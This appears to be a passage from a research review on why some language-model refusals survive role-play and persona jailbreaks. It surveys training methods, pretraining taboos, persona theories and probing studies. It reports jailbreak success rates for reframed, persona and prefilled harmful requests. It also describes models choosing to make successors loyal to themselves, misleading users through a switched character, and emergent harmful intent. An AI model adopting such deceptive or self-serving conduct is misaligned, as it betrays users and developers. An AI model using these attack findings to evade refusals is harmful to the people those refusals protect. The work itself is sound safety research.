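Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Training lowers this difference, so the student learns to avoid words that the teacher is unlikely to use in reply to the plain request. The student trains on its own answers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it would copy answers the teacher had generated in advance.

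The researchers trained the three models on only 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and reframed versions of them. Reframed versions of 100 other requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training and 0% to 1% afterwards. The researchers then trained a new attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded on about 97% of requests against the untrained models and almost none against the trained ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, about 5% of attacks still succeeded, though the paper's abstract implies 13%.

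A hundred pairs were enough, which counts against the idea that robustness needs a great many examples. This was presumably because the models already refused the plain requests and only had to extend those refusals to new framings. The training method also mattered, and counting examples would not reveal its effect. Ordinary fine-tuning made one model, gpt-oss-20b, refuse far too often and reduced its scores on three general tests to single digits.

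*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* shows which examples are most useful for safety training. It sampled 64 answers from the model for each of 5,000 reframed harmful requests and kept only the requests that sometimes produced harmful answers and sometimes didn't. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,607 requests never produced a harmful answer, so they were of no use for training. Training on the hardest half of the 2,388 requests kept reduced attack success on one test from 11.5% to 2.1%.

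Training on the hardest requests also gave better protection than training on randomly chosen ones after the researchers mixed in harmless look-alikes. Two categories could therefore have the same number of refusals, in equally varied framings, and still differ in robustness because one had harder examples.

The work closest to the question of role-play is *Disentangling Intent from Role*, in which Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose that a well-trained model's safety should not depend on its character. For any persona prompt $p$ and harmful request $q$, they want

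$$\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q).$$

This nearly defines a refusal beneath the persona, but the researchers present it as a goal for training, not a fact about existing models. They searched automatically for personas that weaken refusals, then trained the model on 10,000 preference pairs built from 100 of those personas, another 10,000 pairs without personas, and 15,000 ordinary examples to keep it useful. An extra term in the loss penalized the model when its answer in character differed from its answer out of character.

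The tests used different personas, which the researchers had developed against another model.

| Average attack success | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no persona | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Untrained, new personas | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Trained without the extra term, new personas | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Fully trained, new personas | 5.4% | 5.2% |

After training, the models answered harmfully under new personas about as often as they had before training with no persona. Their scores on a role-play test hardly changed, with character consistency going from 2.83 to 2.82 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 for Llama, so a general loss of role-play ability can't explain the improvement. The models did become somewhat more cautious, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama.

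Both models kept about 92% of the improvement without the extra term, so most of it came from ordinary training on data that included many personas. This is good evidence that training on varied personas can produce refusals that hold across characters, the kind the layered-character explanation describes. It doesn't show that existing models acquired their robust refusals this way.

It also doesn't explain differences between categories. The extra term pulls each answer in character towards the model's answer without a character, so it doesn't help with requests that the model already answers harmfully when asked plainly. If refusals in a category were weak to begin with, they would stay weak whichever character the model played.

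### What developers' data contain

These experiments show what training coverage can do. Whether it explains the refusals that survive role-play in existing models depends on the data their developers used, and there is little evidence about that data.

Publicly available safety datasets cover some categories more heavily than others. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found too many about fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes, and few about self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy. Wu and colleagues sorted six datasets using a different set of categories and found that most requests fell into categories such as violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content.

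These counts only partly match the behavior reported earlier. The many examples about violent crime would fit Llama-2-7B's relatively strong resistance to requests for terrorist content. But there are also many examples about breaking into computer systems, and Llama-2-7B resisted requests for malicious software least. Its private refusal data may differ greatly from the public sets. If they are similar, example counts alone would predict the wrong result for malicious software.

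Denser training within a category seems to help a little. When Wu and colleagues trained one model on two categories of harm and another on all fourteen, the first model did somewhat better on its two categories and worse on the rest. A gain this small might not explain a gap as wide as the one between terrorist content and malicious software in Llama-2-7B.

Counting requests is also an unreliable way to measure a category's coverage. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that a harmful request drops out of the training data if the process that generates and filters refusals never produces an acceptable one. A category could therefore start with as many requests as the others and finish with fewer refusals. One remedy is to keep retrying while steering the model harder towards refusal. Another is to attach a neutral refusal from a different request, which restores the number of refusals but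 adds little variety to the answers.

Researchers can at least count the examples in open datasets. The dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* contains 50,050 direct and 82,728 reframed harmful requests, developed from 13 categories of risk. *WildGuard* (2024) provides 86,759 items for training a guard model, including direct and reframed requests, refusals and harmful answers. These totals don't show how many refusals each category has, or how many voices those refusals are written in.

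The main weakness of the coverage explanation is that nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can check whether a robust refusal had more coverage, because those companies generally don't publish their refusal data.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning. It found that models from several developers protected some demographic groups better than others, and suggested that safety datasets contain too few examples of attacks on less prominent targets, such as people with disabilities. That may well be right, but the evidence for the gap in the data is the same uneven behavior the gap is supposed to explain.

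The best reply is to make the prediction before measuring the behavior. If a model's training data is open, researchers could sort every refusal example by category, framing and voice, rank the categories by coverage, and only then measure how much a persona prompt reduces each category's refusal margin. If the ranking failed to predict the results, that would count against the coverage explanation.

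Researchers could also retrain the model without the refusals for one category. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, reports that removing all of the safety data changed the model's average safety score but left most of its other skills roughly the same. This suggests that removing a single category would leave most of the model's abilities intact, although it might affect refusals in other categories.

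Removing refusal examples from a category would be more convincing than only counting them. Developers probably write the most refusals for the acts that ordinary people condemn most strongly, and the pretraining text is full of that condemnation too. A category could therefore have both the most refusal data and the most robust refusals without the data causing the robustness.

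## Taboos learned in pretraining

Before refusal training begins, a model has already learned from ordinary text how people react to terrible acts. If those reactions are similar no matter who is speaking, the model may be unlikely to help with some acts whatever character it plays. Refusals in those categories could then survive role-play even if refusal training included very few examples of them.

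It helps to split a base model's chance of a harmful answer by who might be speaking:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{harm} \mid c, x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $c$ ranges over the characters who could be answering it. A persona prompt works mainly on the first factor, by making a vampire or a film villain the likely speaker. It has little effect if the second factor is close to zero for every character. A real network need not work this way, but the formula describes the effect a pretraining taboo would need to have.

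Writers' habits could keep the second factor small. Writers may condemn an act nearly every time they mention it, so that disgust is the likely response to any request for it. They may also rarely publish usable instructions, which leaves the model little to imitate. When a thriller's villain builds a bomb, for example, the author usually leaves out the recipe. Even bad characters may refuse some acts, as when a gangster in a crime novel robs and kills but won't hurt a child.

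Hacking is probably less taboo, because programmers discuss it calmly and publish working code. That might explain why Llama-2-7B only weakly resisted requests for malicious software, which the number of public safety examples did not predict.

A scarcity of harmful instructions in training data is a weaker barrier than it seems, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, where the only harmful questions asked which drug would cause a given injury. One model learned to refuse these questions and never saw an answer to one. It still answered 30.6% of them correctly when the researchers supplied the start of its reply, and 43.2% after some harmless extra training. It had evidently worked backwards from statements about side effects. Removing every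 mention of injuries from the training data prevented nearly all of these answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

### Refusals before safety training

Some base models already refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers probably missed some refusals, because they counted only answers that began with a stock phrase such as an apology.

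The researchers then used Arditi and colleagues' method to look for the refusal direction and found it in the base models. Adding it to the activations raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to more than 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base version, which suggests that chat training mostly strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

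These refusals look like evidence that some refusals come before the assistant persona, but the prompt format may also explain them. The researchers laid out each request as a conversation and labeled the reply as the assistant's, and most assistants in ordinary text are law-abiding people. As one commenter on the post pointed out, a base model would probably expect fewer scruples from a "henchman".

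The same discussion includes a test of Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset. With only speaker labels in the prompt, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. The weights were the same, so most of the refusals depended on the description of the character. A base model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence for a taboo that applies to every character, unless the test includes characters other than assistants.

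### Chatbot refusals in the pretraining text

Some of these refusals may have originated with chatbots. ChatGPT's answers have spread across the web since its release in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out later, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. Developers also shape pretraining text more than they used to. Commenters noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and examples of instructions.

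LLaMA 1 is a cleaner case because its web text dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction also did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. It was a weak model that sometimes repeated the request, which could account for part of the difference.

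Olmo-3-7B's training data is public. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found typical chatbot refusals in both the model's main pretraining text and the more specialized text that followed. They gave the base model the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and in some runs they also supplied the first few tokens of the answer. Two of these openings used the same word and differed only in what came before it.

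| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Unsafe requests answered harmfully | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
| The word on the same line | 38.3% | 42.4% | 9.2% |
| The word after a paragraph break | 81.9% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's specialized text, which are documents in which a model thinks through a problem before answering it. When the word followed a paragraph break, the base model tended to reason about the request first and could notice that it was harmful. The model usually answered immediately if the word was on the same line.

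The researchers showed with math problems that training data can create such associations. When they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout the specialized text and retrained the model, "chicken" triggered reasoning too. They did not repeat this experiment with refusals. The safety benefit also didn't extend to two Qwen3 base models, which refused unsafe requests less often with the paragraph-break version.

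The difference between 42.4% and 0.2% is 5.9 in log-odds, more than the drop of 5 assumed for a persona prompt in the earlier examples. The refusal rate changed by only 2.0 in log-odds. The two changes differ because the answers that were not refusals also became safer. The judge labeled 69% of them harmful when the word was on the same line and 1% when there was a paragraph break.

This model's apparent reluctance depends so heavily on a paragraph break that much of it seems specific to particular kinds of document, rather than a taboo that holds in every context. The averages could still hide a few categories that hardly changed.

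### Changing what the model learns from

A more direct test is to change the pretraining text and see whether behavior changes. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harm and rewrote the milder harmful passages in forms such as a classroom lesson or a conversation between parent and child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request, and into essays on why the act is wrong. The resulting base model produced harmful continuations for 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model trained on ordinary text.

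Instruction tuning that included refusal examples brought both models close to zero. The gap reappeared after further training on harmless math problems, which can weaken refusals. The researchers used this stage to compare mixtures of pretraining text.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
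| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack, which the researchers think happened because the model never learned how to respond to harmful material. This fits the idea that a taboo depends on what writers say about an act rather than on their silence about it, since a filter that removes passages about lynching will also remove many that condemn it.

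The refusal dialogues make it hard to separate taboo from coverage. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and with roles such as student and teacher, so the refusals came from many characters. This is varied refusal training done during pretraining. It ought to help refusals survive role-play, but the tests did not include persona prompts.

Li, Tang and colleagues instead trained models to check their own output. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of pretraining text. After an unsafe passage, the verdict also named the type of harm and the text ended, so that the model would learn to stop. On a set of unfinished harmful prompts, attack success fell from 9.89% for an ordinary base model to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant whose verdicts included a short hint connecting one passage to the next. Maini and colleagues,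 who released the prompts, reported an attack success rate of 44% for their ordinary base model of the same size, so the figures are only comparable within each study.

A verdict follows every passage, whether the speaker is a chemist or a pirate, so the method is in principle similar to the content filter that some supporters of the layered-character explanation propose. But the protection disappeared after ordinary post-training, so safer behavior in a base model doesn't guarantee a safer assistant. When the researchers attacked the finished models by supplying the start of a harmful answer, models with verdicts only in pretraining complied 65% of the time, compared with 64% for models trained without verdicts. The rate was 18% with verdicts only in post-training and 7% with verdicts in both stages.

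*Alignment Pretraining* tested how the portrayal of one character, the AI system, in training text affects a model. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly. They then addressed each base model as an AI and asked it to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

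The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AIs and 51% for the model trained on documents about bad ones. On questions the documents did not cover, those about good AIs reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad AIs had no effect. After identical post-training, and with a system message asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AIs.

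These questions concern an AI's own choices rather than requests for harmful help, and the effect may be tied to the AI character. In a side experiment, the researchers added stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. A model told that it was this entity chose better than the ordinary model. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had also filtered discussion of AI out of the model's training text, which reduces bad choices by itself. But if pretraining can give scruples to one character at a time, a persona prompt might remove them, so they would not be a taboo in the sense needed here.

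### Why a taboo fits both explanations

Suppose a model refuses to help with child abuse whichever character it plays, and its base version also refused. A supporter of the coverage explanation can say that training data caused the refusal, even if the data came from pretraining. A supporter of the layered character explanation can say that the refusal existed before the assistant character did and therefore lies beneath it. Both would be right, so the case doesn't favor either explanation.

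The two explanations differ on the effects of refusal training, so researchers should measure the taboo separately and not count its effect as evidence for either one. Otherwise, its effect will look like coverage where the most condemned acts also have the most refusal examples, and like layering where researchers have equalized the number of examples.

A taboo could also be almost invisible in ordinary tests of a finished assistant. In the earlier toy model, each refusal example raises the margin $m$ in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$. A category that starts with margin $m_0$ and gets $n$ examples then ends with a margin that satisfies

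$$m + e^m = m_0 + e^{m_0} + \eta n,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each training step. Suppose one category starts at 2 because of a taboo, another starts at −2, and $\eta n$ is 1,000. Both end at about 6.9, and only 0.01 remains of the original difference of 4.

If a persona prompt then cancels whatever refusal training added, the margins return to 2 and −2, and the model refuses 88% of requests in the first category and 12% in the second. The two categories had identical refusal training and looked identical in plain tests, but refusals mostly survived role-play only in the first. Without a measurement of the base model, this difference would look like strong evidence for a layered character.

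### Measuring a taboo

These pretraining studies don't separate their main results by category of harm. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, groups its questions by the kind of source that inspired them. So it is still unclear whether the categories that resist role-play are the ones with the strongest taboos.

One measure is how often a base model answers harmfully in each category. Researchers would need to collect it for many characters, including unscrupulous ones, and with varied layouts and openings. If $a_{k,c}$ is the share of requests in category $k$ that the base model answers harmfully as character $c$, the strength of the taboo could be

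$$T_k = \min_c \ln\frac{1-a_{k,c}}{a_{k,c}}.$$

This measure uses the lowest value across characters because a taboo that binds every character must hold even for the least scrupulous one. An average could be high even if one villain were willing to break the taboo.

Researchers could compare the probabilities a model assigns to two short replies, one where the character agrees to help and one where the character declines. This would avoid counting rambling answers as harmless. Neither reply requires dangerous knowledge, so a model wouldn't appear to have a taboo just because it lacks that knowledge.

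Researchers could also count what the pretraining text contains. Maini and colleagues counted phrases linked to 14 categories of harm per million tokens. Phrase counts alone aren't enough, because the same words can appear in a bomb-making manual and a memorial speech. Researchers would have to sort passages by whether they condemn the act, give usable instructions or show a character declining. They should count chatbot refusals separately, as coverage, because these are refusal examples that happen to appear in pretraining.

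The timing of the text also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about good AIs only at the very end of base training reduced bad choices to 0.9%, while spreading ten times as many throughout training reduced them only to 9%. After post-training the order reversed, with bad choices at 15.2% for the model given the late documents and 13.2% for the model given them throughout. A simple count of documents would miss both effects, so corpus counts are better used to check the behavioral measure than to replace it.

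## Safety behavior beneath the assistant persona

A taboo learned in pretraining would make every character reluctant to help with some acts. Post-training might also produce refusals that belong to no character, and these would remain when another character replaces the assistant. People who say that a model's safety behavior lies beneath its persona usually mean something like this. But they have several mechanisms in mind, which would affect role-play differently.

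### A model in three layers

*A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Kulveit, 2024) describes chat models such as Claude as having a surface layer, a character layer and a predictive ground layer. The surface layer consists of near-automatic responses to particular words or situations, much as people say "you too" when a waiter tells them to enjoy their meal. The character layer is a stable personality. A well-trained assistant is unlikely to act against its character, just as Gandalf would be very unlikely to announce near the end of *The Lord of the Rings* that magic is superstition. The ground layer is the prediction machinery, which can model anything from a politician's speech to the output of a computer terminal.

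Kulveit puts standardized refusals in the surface layer, and consistent intentions, resistance to acting out of character and a general notion of goodness in the character layer. The ground layer, according to the post, "does not care or have values the same way as the characters do".

This model does not support the idea that robust refusals lie beneath the character, because it has no layer below the character that would refuse. A refusal that survives role-play would have to come from the character layer, and it would survive because the role never fully replaced the character. Kulveit's account of role-play fits this reading. The ground layer simulates the role while the character layer keeps its core traits, so Claude's version of Socrates still sounds like Claude.

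Deeper layers can override shallower ones. If a user says life seems pointless, the model may give a stock reply about seeking help. Once the user explains that they want a philosophical discussion, the character layer takes over and the reply becomes more thoughtful. Added context should be able to displace a stock refusal in the same way, even without role-play. The ground layer can also override the character, as when a very long prompt makes a harmful answer the most probable continuation.

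The three-layer model therefore predicts that refusals expressing the assistant's values will outlast refusals that are only a trained phrase. How well refusals hold up could then differ between categories, if some requests conflict with a general idea of what is good and others only break a rule. It is less clear why requests for malicious software would succeed so much more easily than requests for terrorist content, since both are plainly harmful.

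The model rests on Kulveit's experience of long conversations with chatbots, and Claude helped write the post. Kulveit says the boundaries between layers blur in practice and that no tools exist to verify the model. Such descriptions may also become self-fulfilling, because language models imitate what they read.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give a more precise account, which they call the persona selection model. Pretraining leaves the network with many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. Hypotheses that made the example's answer likely gain weight, and the others lose it. If the training data $D$ consists of requests $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the weight of a hypothesis $h$ after training is roughly

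$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

Suppose the network starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the assistant, either that it is careful and refuses 95% of harmful requests or that it is careless and refuses 50%. Each refusal in the training data multiplies the odds in favor of the careful assistant by 1.9, so ten refusals bring them to about 600 to 1. More refusals then change almost nothing, because the model already writes as the careful assistant, who still complies with 5% of harmful requests. The model can become stricter only if pretraining also supplied a stricter character.

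Training a model to refuse requests in one category should also strengthen its refusals in others, because someone who won't help with a bomb probably won't help with a poisoning either. If training worked this way, the number of examples in each category would matter much less than the coverage explanation implies.

The formula also implies that refusal training teaches the network about the assistant and nobody else. A trained model that fully takes on the role of Lestat should refuse whatever the base model's Lestat would refuse, and no more. This gives a useful zero point. For a category $k$ and a character $c$, the excess refusal is

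$$E_{k,c} = m^{\text{trained}}_{k,c} - m^{\text{base}}_{k,c},$$

where $m$ is the refusal margin when the model writes as that character. If refusals belong to the assistant alone, $E_{k,c}$ should be close to zero for characters who are nothing like the assistant. Every version of the layered-character explanation needs it to be clearly positive. But a positive value wouldn't prove any of them, since training on refusals in many voices would also produce one.

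Marks and colleagues think this literal reading is somewhat too strong. They cite studies that compared the features of base and post-trained models, where a feature is a pattern of activation that represents a particular concept. A small share of the features, under 1% in one study, existed only after post-training, and these often had to do with refusal. This suggests that post-training adds something to refusal as well as selecting a character who refuses, though *Base LLMs refuse too* found a working refusal direction in some base models.

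They still expect characters to explain most of what an assistant does. The answers in post-training data are the kind a helpful and decent person might give, and a pretrained network can already write such a character. Adjusting that character is probably easier for training than building a new mechanism. By the same reasoning, refusal training should mostly produce a scrupulous assistant rather than a separate safeguard. A separate safeguard seems more likely for a rule that no ordinary character would follow.

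Much of the support for the theory comes from models that generalize in surprising ways. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a desire to harm people, and one trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states. In both cases, training the model in one habit seems to have made it take on the whole character of someone who would have that habit.

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are just inexperienced, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm it. One of the three researchers replied that the code in those experiments contained blatant vulnerabilities that an honest programmer would rarely insert. The commenter accepted that the bird example was harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions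 made in advance. The same objection applies to theories about which refusals survive role-play, because people proposed most of them after seeing the behavior.

### What might exist besides the assistant

The persona selection model leaves open how much of a model's behavior the assistant persona accounts for, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. In what they call the operating system view, the network is an engine that runs characters and has no goals of its own. Post-training may make small changes to the engine, such as adding a filter that all text must pass through. At the other extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network has its own goals, possibly very alien ones, and plays the assistant only because this serves them.

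Between these extremes, a simple mechanism, called the router, might choose which character the model plays. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a character who lies, or the router could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 when such questions come up. In the second case, the model misleads the user even though the character is honest.

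There might also be another character between the network and the assistant, like an actor playing a part. This actor might portray the assistant faithfully or distort the role to serve its own goals. Alternatively, the model might be generating a story in which the plot, rather than any character's wishes, determines what happens to the assistant.

Some of these views allow the assistant to differ from other roles. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which part of a language model could count as an individual, calls the assistant a "privileged persona" and proposes that personas occupy stable regions that draw the model's behavior towards them. A persona prompt would then push the model out of the assistant's region, and the model might slowly return. This would explain why refusals recovered in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations, even if no safety behavior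 lies beneath the assistant persona.

### Three versions of the layered explanation

The simplest version of the layered-character explanation is a content filter inside the model. Let $a_c$ be the share of requests that character $c$ would answer harmfully without the filter, and let $b$ be the share of harmful answers that the filter stops. Counting stopped answers as refusals, the refusal rate is

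$$p_c = 1 - a_c(1-b).$$

Suppose the filter stops 99% of harmful answers. An assistant who would comply 1% of the time then refuses 99.99% of requests, a villain who would comply half the time refuses 99.5%, and a villain who would always comply refuses 99%. Their refusal margins are 9.2, 5.3 and 4.6.

The margin falls by half between the assistant and the worst villain because the assistant's own scruples disappear, even though the filter never changes. A drop in margin under a persona prompt therefore doesn't rule out a filter. A floor on the refusal rate would reveal one. In this example, the rate never falls below 99%, no matter how willing the character is, whereas without the filter it would fall to zero for a willing enough character.

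A filter responds to the content of the text, not to who is speaking. It should therefore work equally well when there is no character, as in the middle of a chemistry manual, and it should leave a villain's harmless threats and boasts alone.

A router could produce much the same behavior. When a request is harmful, it might switch from the villain back to the assistant, who then refuses. The difference should be noticeable because the refusal would be in the assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues also expect a router to be crude and to generalize poorly beyond the kinds of conversation in its training, so it might fail on unfamiliar requests.

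Persona leakage, in which the assistant's traits partly carry over to other characters, is a different mechanism. A simple way to express it is

$$m_c = m^0_c + \lambda_c\,\Delta,$$

where $m^0_c$ is the character's refusal margin before refusal training, $\Delta$ is what that training added to the assistant's margin, and $\lambda_c$ is the fraction that reaches character $c$. The fraction should be close to 1 for a kindly librarian and much smaller for a convincing villain. Refusals would weaken gradually as characters became less like the assistant, and other traits, such as politeness, would probably fade along with them.

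Some evidence suggests that similarity between personas controls how traits spread. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which characters behaved differently when a certain trigger appeared. The models then tended to behave like whichever character was more like an assistant. The effect extended to other personas set in the system message and to personas created in base models by examples in the prompt. But these traits spread from story characters to the assistant, whereas leakage goes from the assistant to characters, and the behaviors were not refusals.

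Leakage would also help explain the finding in *Too Good to be Bad* that models play villains badly. In Kulveit's explanation of role-play, the assistant's core traits likewise persist under the role.

In the remaining version, an actor or the network itself has its own preferences. A faithful actor would play a murderous character as written and answer the request, so it doesn't support the layered-character explanation. Only an unfaithful actor, or a network with its own aversion to harm, would keep refusing. Because an actor is still a character, its influence might disappear in a chemistry manual, which has no role to perform. The network's own preferences should remain there, and they should also affect harmless text that leads to an outcome the network disfavors.

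| What produces the refusal | When a convincing villain replaces the assistant | When there is no dialogue or assistant | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant persona alone | Falls to the base model's level for that villain | Same as the base model | Refusals in one category strengthen others |
| A content filter | Falls no further than a fixed floor | Same floor | Harmless villainy is unaffected |
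| Persona leakage | Weakens as the character becomes less like the assistant | Remains in part | Other assistant traits appear too |
| An unfaithful actor | Holds while the actor's preference is strong | May disappear | The role is distorted in other ways |
| The network's own preferences | Holds while the preference is strong | Holds | Harmless choices also favor preferred outcomes |

Removing the dialogue and the assistant from a text may not remove every character. Even an instruction manual has an implied author, and a network that predicts text may model that author much as it models a speaker. A refusal in such a document shows that the model can refuse without the usual chat format, but not that it is writing without a character.

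### A coin flip and an unfinished document

In one example of model behavior outside the assistant's turn, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue. The message offered the assistant two tasks, to be chosen by a coin flip. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

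The researchers repeated this with 50 variants, pairing each of five tasks the model tends to choose with each of five it tends to avoid. They tested each pair with both assignments of tasks to heads and tails, so a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the findings. The trained model gave a much higher probability to the coin flip outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

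This comparison is good evidence that post-training caused the effect. The text was also the user's, so the assistant was not simply expressing its preference in its own reply. But a filter that removes harmful text would not block a harmless word like "tails" unless it also responded to where the text was heading, so the result fits leakage or underlying preferences better.

Alternatively, the model may simply have learned that conversations continue with ordinary tasks, since most conversations in post-training probably concern them. Testing a helpful-only model could check this. If that model favored the dice problem just as strongly, refusal training would not be the cause.

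Another check would be to tell the model beforehand that the assistant in the conversation is a villain. If the preference for the dice problem disappeared or reversed, it would depend on the assistant's character. If it stayed the same, something other than the current character would have to be producing it.

The other observation is closer to refusal. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user, assistant or chat format. The model always changed the subject immediately, without adding another instruction. They say post-trained models in general strongly resist writing some kinds of extremely harmful content, even outside the assistant's turn.

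When a model refuses to continue an unfinished document about biological weapons outside the assistant persona, the cause could be a filter, the assistant's scruples carrying over, or a preference of the underlying network. It could also be dense and varied refusal training. A developer has good reason to write many example refusals about biological weapons, and some may involve unfinished documents. Training on those would teach the model to refuse to continue such documents.

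Marks and colleagues report a base-model result for the coin flip but not for the document. The base model might also have changed the subject, either because of a pretraining taboo or because its training text contained few such instructions to imitate. They also don't compare categories, so we don't know whether the model would have responded the same way to a similar document about malicious software or fraud, or completed it. Without that comparison, the observation can't explain why some refusals survive role-play and others don't.

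When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file for a programming notebook and, as a base model might, continued the file instead of writing a poem. The assistant's helpfulness didn't show up there, even though its reluctance to do harm did in the weapon document. If leakage explains both results, some traits must leak much further than others. The examples come from different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

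The researchers do not think these observations are much evidence for any of their views, since each view can explain them. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences that mirror the assistant's. On the narrative view, the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. On the operating system view, the assistant's traits have leaked into other text. The observations count against the extreme position that a post-trained model still only predicts ordinary text.

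A commenter replying to Marks and colleagues treats the coin flip as stronger evidence than they do, arguing that alignment training gives the model an "authorial voice" that influences every character it writes, including the user. Leakage would also explain the coin flip, and the commenter offers no test to distinguish the two. In the same discussion, one of the researchers says there isn't yet good evidence about how complete persona theory is, because behavior such as seeking power could come from a character or from the network itself. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more critical, arguing that the theory is already an incomplete model of how AI behaves.

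### Looking for preferences shared by every character

If the network itself had an aversion to harm, some trace of it should appear whichever character the network played. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to complete, and gave each task a score that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, using only the default assistant's choices.

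The probe also predicted the choices of other characters when applied to them. The clearest case was an evil character whose task scores were negatively correlated with the assistant's (r = −0.15). If the probe had only predicted what the assistant would like, its predictions for this character should have been wrong more often than right. Instead, they were weakly but positively correlated with the evil character's own scores (r = 0.24).

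The researchers also paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic and supplied answers that carried out the tasks. On average, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the assistant, but 1.15 higher when Gemma was the evil character. A probe trained on a separate text-reading model, which processed the same text without playing the character, still scored the harmful tasks lower. The switch therefore seems to depend on something in Gemma's activations beyond the words themselves.

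The characters thus share a way of encoding preferences, but the preferences differ from one character to another. Gilg and colleagues tested seven personas and found no clear sign that all of them were drawn towards one set of preferences. This is evidence, at least in these models, against a single agent with a strong aversion to harm underlying every persona. It doesn't rule out a content filter, which needs no preferences, or an aversion limited to a few extreme categories that the averages would hide. A linear probe trained on choices between tasks might also miss the mechanism that produces refusals.

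The evil character's preference is weaker than the assistant's, which might mean that some of the assistant's aversion carries over into the role. But the two characters need not have equally strong preferences, and the persona prompt may have only partly worked.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) approached the question by training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief. If the network merely predicts what the character Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the error when told that it is Qwen3, but not when told that it is Claude. If the network is better described as being a helpful character, it should use its knowledge to answer correctly under either name.

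For most harmless errors, such as an obscure mistake in biochemistry, the model repeated the false belief more often when told that it was Qwen3. It did this much less when the belief could hurt a user. Something kept the model from predicting its character's dangerous mistakes, and the researchers suggest that this makes the network look like an actor with values. They also offer an explanation based on the three-layer model, in which a character layer that favors safety works against the ground layer's prediction.

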